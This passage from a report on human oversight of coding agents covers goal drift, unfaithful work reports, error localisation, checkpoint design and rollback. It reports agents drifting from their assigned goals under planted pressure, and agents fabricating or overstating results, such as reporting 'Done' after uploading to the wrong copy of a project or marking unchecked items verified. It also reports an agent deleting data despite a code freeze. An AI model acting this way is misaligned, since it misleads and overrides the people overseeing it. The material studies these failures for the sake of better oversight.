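| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 3% | 46% |

The developer notices the problem at version 4 if they compare it with the original, but never notices if they compare each version only with the previous one. Real projects also change in ways people want, though, so comparing against an old version gets harder over time. After twenty rounds, the developer has to separate the changes they requested from those they didn't.

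Safety problems can build up in a similar way. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines safety drift as a sequence of actions that each look safe in context but together break a safety rule. Reading an internal document that contains passwords may be fine, and so may sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other may leak the passwords.

Instructions can also loosen as agents summarise them or pass them on. In an example from *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), the rule "do not delete outside auth", which limits deletion to one part of a project, becomes "clean up irrelevant files". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to repeated summarising and recommends periodically checking the current summary against a stored original that the agent can't alter.

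### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers first measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective, in tasks other than programming. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before anything else, they told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. They then used news articles and emails to pressure it towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The drift score was how far this pressure reduced the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal. An agent whose share fell from 80% without pressure to 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

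When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced them considerably. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a time and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs.

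The agents drifted more through inaction than through action. They often bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. A reviewer who read the list of trades might find nothing wrong with any of them, because the problem was a sale that never happened. Asking the agents about their goal could help reviewers, however. When Arike and colleagues did this at the end, the agents that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal.

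Newer models resist this kind of pressure better, but many will continue drift already in the record. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation for 30 steps, and every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal. They then had each model continue for ten more steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

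In a related test, most models correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept old holdings that conflicted with it. Asking these agents about their goal would have falsely reassured a reviewer. The same could happen in programming if an agent takes over a project, correctly describes what the user wants, and leaves its predecessor's mistakes in place.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested drift in coding directly. In each run, an agent had one rule in its standing instructions and received 12 programming requests in random order. Comments in the code argued against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about a legal investigation. The researchers ran each of three models ten times in each condition.

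In one condition, the rule required the agent to reuse an earlier login check to save time, while the comments recommended a fresh check for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often as the runs went on, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

Many developers would welcome a drift towards more careful code, but one who checked only the first few requests could have concluded that GPT-5 mini would keep to the rule. Anyone able to add comments to a project could also use the same pressure to override its owner's instructions. Drift also made code less careful in a privacy test, where Grok Code Fast 1 exported personal records and told the user that it had not anonymised them.

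Someone who knew the rule could find these violations easily. Saebo and colleagues counted them mainly by searching the code for specific text, such as the call that performs a fresh login check. Their projects were small, and they chose rules that code either clearly follows or clearly breaks. A rule such as "keep the design simple" would be much harder to check.

*ContextEcho* (2026) looks for less obvious changes by freezing long coding sessions at different points and questioning the model from each one. Using 57 real sessions, it found that even frontier models can drift from their usual manner as assistants. A model's manner can change without its goals changing, but researchers can use the same method to look for changes that an agent's ordinary output may not reveal.

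### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced how faults spread through 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The runs came from two public collections, and 88 were attempts to answer difficult questions using tools such as web browsers and code. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, the point where the failure became visible, and any evidence against the error before then.

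In those 88 runs, the fault appeared a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95, the most common faults were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a check that the agent never performed.

| What happened | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| The record contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
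| An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong | 29 (31%) |
| A retry, new plan or other response followed | 34 |
| The response fully removed the error | 0 |

In 88% of the runs with contrary evidence, no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

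Even when an agent noticed a problem, it didn't fully correct it. Typically, the coordinating agent noticed that the work was looping and chose a different next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have fixed the problem in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had reached state that the agent shared with others.

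Some misleading results came from the harness rather than from an agent. The researchers searched the text of all 58 runs of one system in the larger collection. In 26 of them, a content filter had cut off the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who saw only the answer couldn't have known this.

Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading each one in full. The study does not measure how often human annotators would agree with it. In 52 of the 88 question-answering runs, Claude placed the fault within one step of the decisive mistake that a person had marked earlier, but the two labels are defined differently, so this is only a partial check.

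The annotator also knew that every run had failed, which makes it much easier to recognise a contradiction as important. A reviewer usually doesn't know whether a run has failed. Successful runs may contain many apparent contradictions that turn out to be harmless, but the study included only failures, so it can't show how many.

### Early errors are the hardest to locate

A reviewer who knows that a run failed may still not find where it went wrong. TrajAudit, an automatic tool for locating the error, uses the failed test to guess where the problem lies, hides most of the tool output in the log, and lets a language model reopen hidden parts as it investigates. To test the tool, two experienced programmers marked the earliest decisive error in each of 102 failed coding runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the exact step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods,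 and came within three steps in 65.7%.

Its accuracy depended strongly on when the error occurred.

| Position of the error | Runs in which TrajAudit found the exact step |
|---|---|
| First 20% of steps | 19% to 26%, depending on the model |
| Middle of the run (35% to 65%) | 54% to 57% |

When TrajAudit was wrong, it picked too late a step 81% of the time, and its picks were 14.5 steps late on average. Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an error in the middle interrupts a stretch of good work, so the tool can detect the change. After an early error, nearly everything in the log rests on the same mistake, leaving little good work for comparison. The visible symptom comes later, often where a flawed plan first appears in code.

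TrajAudit does worst on faults that enter in the first 20% of a run, which could be a serious limitation. In the study of 95 failures, the median fault in question-answering runs entered 18% of the way through, so at least half entered within that first 20%. The two studies used different systems and definitions, so the overlap is only suggestive.

TrajAudit also had information that many reviewers lack, namely that the run had failed and which test had exposed the problem. It would have less information if the program passed its tests but did the wrong thing. More information doesn't necessarily help, though. When the researchers also gave the tool a correct solution, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 49.0%. Newer models may do better than the ones in the study.

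### The agent's report as a sensor

Many reviewers start with the agent's report because it is the quickest thing to read. In control terms, the report is an unusual sensor because the agent writes the reading of its own work.

An agent's report leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions, which had a median of 59 actions. A typical report contained only four claims, and on average reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. Leaving out actions isn't a fault in itself, since reviewers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. But reports on sessions that later needed human correction omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more, so a reviewer can't treat heavy omission as a warning sign.

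The reports were also biased in a way that could hide drift. They matched the work when agents followed their stated plans, but the further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan. This result concerns the types and order of actions, so it doesn't show that the reports were wrong about outcomes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count false claims automatically, but discarded the count because it agreed poorly with a human reader.

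In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by hand. One researcher compared the reports with the records of the work, and another verified the labels. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. An earlier study found agents seriously misrepresenting their success in only 2% of sessions, but the 37.24% includes small mistakes. For example, one report said a list had "infinite scroll" when users had to press a button to load more items.

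The researchers also analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version of a service was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the old version. The checks had passed in both cases, so rereading their results would not have exposed the error.

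A report can also mislead by leaving out a problem, such as a missing file that blocked part of the work. Agents seldom report what they didn't do. Such statements made up only 5.3% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from reports, and these included reassurances such as "I did not modify the config", so the share that admitted to unfinished work was probably smaller. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures such gaps by testing, at several points in a run, how many questions about the state of the task can be answered from the agent's report and how many from the record of its actions. It also compares instructions based on the report alone with those issued once the missing facts are restored, which helps to separate harmless omissions from ones that would change what happens next.

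### Would a better reader find the problem?

On the most encouraging interpretation of these studies, the evidence is often in the log and reviewers just need help finding it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 59.7% when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The log was also the same, so the improvement came from telling the model what to look for and how to check it.

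Estes and colleagues propose giving reviewers a short summary in which every item links to the steps that support it. The summary would separate the agent's claims from what its tools recorded, and show whether a passing check came from the project's own tests or from a script the agent wrote. A reviewer could then check one doubtful claim in a minute instead of reading for three hours. In the study of 95 failures, Claude judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 70 runs, but Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun the systems with such a reader to test this.

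False alarms could undo much of this benefit. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs have drifted, and that an automatic reader flags 72% of those and 10% of the sound runs. The 72% assumes that the reader recognises contrary evidence whenever there is any, and the other numbers are invented. The reader would raise 36 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. People who approve almost every permission prompt after the first few dozen may well start dismissing these alarms too.

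Logs may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Logs would still record an agent's actions, but a reviewer might not be able to tell why the agent chose them. This matters most for early errors, which may exist only as a mistaken plan until the agent writes code.

A better reader can help more when it has something to compare the work with. It can detect a false report by checking the log, and a broken rule by checking the original instruction, if somebody kept it. There is strong evidence for optimism in these cases. But if the agent misunderstood the request, its log and report may agree completely, and only the person can spot the mistake.

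## Which checkpoints keep human correction working?

An agent can misread a request in ways that only the person who made it can recognise, so that person has to look at the work at some point. Checking every step wears people out, but if they check only at the end, the agent can build on its mistakes for the whole run. Most teams therefore need a few well-chosen checkpoints where a person, or a reviewer acting for them, can inspect the work and redirect it.

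### Six kinds of checkpoint

In a chat, a person can use their turn to correct an error, supply missing information or forbid an action. Common checkpoint designs differ in which of these they preserve.

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What can still change | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a plan | The proposed approach, before the agent builds anything | Everything | Missing information, and a veto over the approach |
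| Check at fixed intervals | The work so far | Later steps, and earlier ones that someone can reverse | Error correction and missing information |
| Check triggered by an event | Whatever set off the trigger | The action itself, if the trigger fires before it | A veto or error correction, but only for problems the trigger detects |
| Question from the agent | One choice and its options | That choice and everything that depends on it | Missing information |
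| Approval before an irreversible action | The command and its target | Whether the action happens | The veto |
| Review of finished changes | Final code, test results and the agent's report | Code that nobody has released yet | Error correction, and a veto over release |

Reviewing a plan lets a person influence much of an agent's work with little reading. Users already take plans seriously, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents. A plan can also expose a wrong idea before the agent acts on it. In the Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues studied, anyone who knew the library would have seen the mistake if a plan had named the class the agent meant to change.

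But a plan can't cover choices that come up later. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent whose plans they could edit before it started. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

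A question at that moment would have exposed the guess. Participants liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them, preferably several per interruption. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one of them because the agent raised it. But an agent can ask only about choices it recognises, and agents seldom asked in most of the harnesses that Huang and colleagues tested.

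Approval before an irreversible action protects people only if a refusal stops the action. Jarmak contrasts an effective gate with an advisory review, where a reviewer can reject the action but the agent can still take it. Lemkin's code freeze was advisory in this sense, since the agent could still delete the data.

### Checks triggered by events

A wireless thermometer can save its battery by sending a reading only when the room is more than half a degree from the target. Engineers call this event-triggered control. If e(t) is the error and θ is the threshold, the rule is to send feedback when

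|e(t)| > θ

On a mild day, the thermometer may send no readings for hours. The room still stays close to the target temperature, because any larger error triggers a reading.

This method saves transmissions, but the thermometer still has to measure the temperature regularly. With coding agents, teams want to save human attention, and nothing measures the gap between the work and the person's wishes while the person is away. The trigger therefore has to use something software can measure, such as risk, lack of progress or the agent's uncertainty, and it will miss any error that doesn't affect that measurement.

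Risk is the easiest of these to measure. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's rules for its own staff. Codex can view proposed code changes without asking, but it needs approval to contact an unfamiliar internet domain. Administrators can enforce limits that users can't override. These rules are based on what an action could reach, not on whether the user wanted it. An agent could remove a search box that the user wanted to keep on a web page without leaving the sandbox or contacting anyone, so it wouldn't have to ask for approval.

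A harness can also alert a person when the same test keeps failing or the agent repeats itself. This helps when an agent is stuck, but not when it is making rapid progress towards the wrong goal.

Uncertainty is harder to use because agents differ in how well they know when they are wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agent systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in every answer. Answers with enough confidence went through automatically, and the rest went to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

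R = (1 − h)·s + h·r

where h is the share of cases that go to a person, s is the success rate on the cases that don't, and r is the person's success rate on the cases they review. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that r was 90%. They chose each system's confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system had to show with 95% confidence that reliability was at least 76%, if the assumption about reviewers held.

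| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases that went to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still pass | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work. By the formula, about 84% of the answers that Sonnet 5 sent through automatically were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Across all 16 systems, how well confidence identified wrong answers was essentially unrelated to accuracy, so a team can't assume that a more accurate agent will be better at choosing which answers to send to a human.

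Some of the gap between 39.2% and 29.6% may come from which thresholds were available. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and better at separating right from wrong answers, but its nearest usable threshold overshot the target, and 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3.

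The assumption about reviewers is also generous. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people fixed only 39% of silent defects. Clinical audits are different work, but at that rate neither system in the table would pass. Better agents alone can't solve this problem, because the reliability of cases sent to a person still depends on that person's review.

### Learning when to ask

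Developers differ in how much of an agent's work they want to see, and the same developer may want close control over one file and little over another. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21) and losing their understanding of the code (12).

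Shukla and colleagues built an agent, Hedwig, that learns from its user's responses when to check in. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it affects, and how often the developer approved or refused similar actions. In their demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later inspection, and those below 0.20 waited for the developer. Fixed rules, such as never writing to the folder of production settings, applied regardless of the score.

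Hedwig can also ask questions on its own initiative. In the demonstration, it asked whether a new function should follow the project's existing pattern or use a simpler one. It stored the developer's answer and used it in the next session instead of asking again.

The researchers evaluated Hedwig by giving it and Claude Code two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. Another model judged which changes an imaginary developer would want to review.

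| Imaginary developer | Changes needing review | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Code had the same preferences in a written instruction file. For the cautious developer, it missed two changes to what a function accepts as input, despite a specific instruction in the file to ask about such changes. Hedwig caught both, but it sometimes interrupted unnecessarily.

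This demonstration isn't strong evidence because the researchers ran each condition once, used invented approval histories, and didn't test Hedwig with real developers. They also left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a change is reversible, which is a serious safety gap.

A system that learns from approvals could mistake inattention for trust and stop prompting the users who most need a reminder to check its actions. Hedwig infers that developers want fewer check-ins if they have approved at least 90% of past actions. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones too.

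### How far apart should regular checks be?

Because every trigger misses something, a long run also needs checks that happen even when nothing looks wrong. Suppose a check costs as much as C steps of work, errors arrive at a rate of λ per step, and each check catches every error since the last one. With T steps between checks, checking costs C/T per step. An error waits an average of T/2 steps until the next check, and the agent has to redo the work it did in the meantime. The total cost per step is

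K(T) = C/T + λT/2

The cost is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + λ/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2C/λ)

If a check costs 10 steps and one step in 100 introduces an error, the best interval is √2,000, or about 45 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking, per step | Cost of wasted work, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 45 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
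| 90 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Checking every 10 steps adds as much overhead as checking every 200. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the overhead by only 25%, so a team can move a check to the nearest milestone, which most developers in the Hedwig survey would prefer.

The formula has the same form as the one Young derived for computer crashes in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). A program saved its progress at intervals so that a crash wouldn't make it start over. At one IBM installation, failures came 14.72 hours apart on average and saving took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used Young's rule for fifty years.

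Young assumed that someone noticed a failure about when it happened, so a checkpoint only had to save the work. With an agent, the reviewer also has to find the error at the checkpoint. A reviewer who can tell that something is wrong but not where may have to discard the whole interval instead of half of it. The loss from errors then doubles to λT, and the best interval falls to √(C/λ), or about 32 steps.

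Triggers allow longer intervals between regular checks. If triggers catch a share s of errors as soon as they happen, the regular checks have to find only the rest, and the interval becomes √(2C/(λ(1 − s))). Triggers that catch three quarters of errors would double the interval from 45 steps to 89. Regular checks are still necessary unless the triggers catch every error.

### A test of checks during the run

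Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) developed a more detailed version of this calculation and tested it on people. They first watched eight users deal with agents' mistakes. Most users checked whether the result was right, went through the steps from the start to find the error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

Their method works backwards from the end of a task. For each place where the next check could go, it adds the time to confirm the result to the expected time for finding and correcting any error and redoing the work. It allows a different error rate for each step, so it puts more checks where the agent is less reliable. For a 16-step task, it placed checks after nearly every step if the agent got 70% of steps right, and only at the end if it got 99% right. The simpler formula gives a similar result at 99%. A check in that task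 took about as long as a step, so C = 1 and T = √(2/0.01), or about 14 steps.

In the experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. When they checked its work during the task, they finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Each check also took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider, and 81% of participants preferred checking along the way.

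| When the agent made its mistake | Effect of checks during the task on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Faults in failed runs tend to enter early, which is a good reason to place the first check sooner than equal spacing would. The experiment used tasks of only 8 to 16 steps, with clear right answers and mistakes the researchers planted. It measured time saved, so it can't show how many harmful errors the checks would prevent in a long coding run.

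### The trap of checking more often

Real checks miss errors. Suppose that each check catches an existing error with probability c. The error waits T/2 steps for its first check, then survives an average of (1 − c)/c checks, each of which adds another T steps. The total wait is T(1/c − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T = √(C/(λ(1/c − 1/2)))

Here are the results with C = 10 and λ = 0.01, as before.

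| Share of errors each check catches | Best interval | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 steps | 0.45 |
| 50% | 26 steps | 0.77 |
| 25% | 17 steps | 1.18 |
| 10% | 10 steps | 1.95 |

When checks catch fewer errors, the formula gives a shorter interval between them. But more frequent checks cause approval fatigue, which can lower c and shorten the interval further. A developer who catches half the errors would check every 26 steps. If they began to skim and caught only a quarter, the interval would drop to 17 steps, which would give them even more reason to skim.

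A slower, more careful check can be better than a quick one. At the best interval between checks, the loss per step is 2√(λC(1/c − 1/2)). With a quick check that takes as long as 10 steps and catches 25% of errors, the loss is 1.18. A check that takes three times as long and catches 90% lowers the loss to 0.86, and the developer needs to run it only every 70 steps. These numbers are illustrative, but a team with inattentive reviewers should probably try fewer, better checks before adding more.

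All these formulas leave out irreversible harm. They measure an error by the work the agent has to redo, so a mistake at step 3 that someone finds at step 45 counts as 42 steps, even if step 3 deleted the only copy of a database. Actions like this need approval beforehand, whatever interval the formula gives.

### What to show at a check

The catch rate also depends on what the person sees. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use three kinds of summary to judge answers that an agent had already produced. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

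People recognized the agent's wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A mistake in one step can be easy to miss when the overall sequence looks sensible, which is also a reason not to rely on an approved plan alone.

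The researchers then built a display that marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the assumptions, and linked both to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new participants compared it with an ordinary log.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

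The new display didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. It seemed to help people recognise errors faster, though with so few participants this could be chance. More worryingly, people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it. The display may have encouraged this, because it put a green tick beside any requirement recorded as met in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their display on question-answering tasks where participants could search the web for the answers themselves, so its effect on code review may differ. The display probably lowers C, the cost of a check in the formula, but they haven't shown that it raises c. To raise c, a display would probably need to base its ticks on evidence the agent didn't write, such as test results or a direct look at the database.

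The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping, because it lets people supply information they didn't know was missing. Participants praised it for showing that the agent could have made other choices. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which an ordinary list of completed steps tends to leave out.

### Saved states and the limits of rollback

Checking late is less harmful if the agent can go back to an earlier state. A saved state may include the project's files, a copy of the database and the agent's own context. Restoring it is called rollback. Rollback is easy for code because version control keeps every saved version, so a developer can discard 50 bad steps in seconds.

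Rollback returns the agent to the plan it had when someone saved the state, so it would not have been enough in most of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. The person has to correct the instruction as well as restore the files.

Rollback also can't undo effects outside the saved state. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a project. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait, but the account would have kept its new name.

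Rollback can cause new harm, as when an agent returns to a state before it made a payment and pays again. Ordinary software avoids this by giving every attempt at a payment the same identifier, so the bank can recognise a duplicate. An agent may word its request differently when it retries, so an identifier based on the original request may no longer match. Jarmak's remedy is to record the intended action and its identifier before the agent acts, and to reuse that identifier in any retry.

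A backup is also useless if the agent can destroy it. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same access rights covered both the main data and the recovery data. A warning in the prompt doesn't remove those rights, so the backup needs to be somewhere the agent's credentials don't work.

### A 200-step database migration

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's address as one line of text and wants separate fields for street, town and postcode. An agent has to write the conversion, test it on a copy, update the live database and eventually delete the old field. The work takes 200 steps, and the earlier values of C and λ apply, so regular checks should be about 45 steps apart.

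| Step | Checkpoint | What the developer sees | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Approval of the plan | The approach and its assumptions | Supply missing information |
| 38 | Question after a trigger | Addresses the program can't split | Supply missing information |
| 60 | Regular check | Twenty addresses before and after conversion | Correct errors |
| 105 | Regular check | A full rehearsal on a copy, and a test of the backup | Correct errors |
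| 150 | Approval before changing live data | The exact command, its target and the expected number of changes | Forbid the action if necessary |
| 195 | Review of finished changes | Code, log and results | Correct errors |
| 200 | Approval before deletion, a week later | Any problems since the change | Forbid the action if necessary |

The developer approves the plan at step 15, when the agent has read the code but changed nothing. Waiting until step 45 would let the agent build on any wrong idea it picked up while reading. The plan lists its assumptions, including that every address has a postcode. The developer knows that some customers live in countries without postcodes and tells the agent.

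At step 38, the program fails to split 4,000 addresses. The shop could leave the new fields blank or copy the whole address into the first one, and no test can determine which it would prefer. The developer has set the harness to stop the agent if more than 1% of addresses fail, so the question comes up even if the agent doesn't recognise that it has a choice to make.

At the step 60 check, the developer compares ten random converted addresses and the ten longest in the database with the originals, because the agent wrote its tests from its own understanding of the task. The developer sees that flat numbers are in the town field, and the agent corrects the program and adds a test. At this point the mistake affects only a copy.

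By step 105, the agent has rehearsed the whole migration on a full-sized copy of the data. The developer checks that no customer records are missing, then restores the backup to a spare machine, because they can't rely on an untested backup at step 150.

Between these checks, the harness calls the developer if the same test fails three times or the number of customers changes. It doesn't need a trigger for early changes to the live database because the agent doesn't have the database password yet.

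At step 150, the developer reads the command and supplies a temporary password that doesn't give access to the backup. If they refuse, the agent can't continue. The command adds the new fields but leaves the old one in place, so the shop can correct a bad conversion without restoring the backup, which would erase every order customers placed since the developer made it.

The review at step 195 comes before the agent's work is final. The developer compares the code with the approved plan and searches the log for actions outside the project. They look at the addresses in the live database themselves instead of relying on the agent's report that the migration succeeded.

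Only step 200 destroys information, so the developer postpones it for a week and requires separate approval for it. During that week, a courier who can't find a house or a customer with a misprinted label may reveal an error that nobody thought to test for. The shop can still fix the error as long as the agent hasn't deleted the old field.
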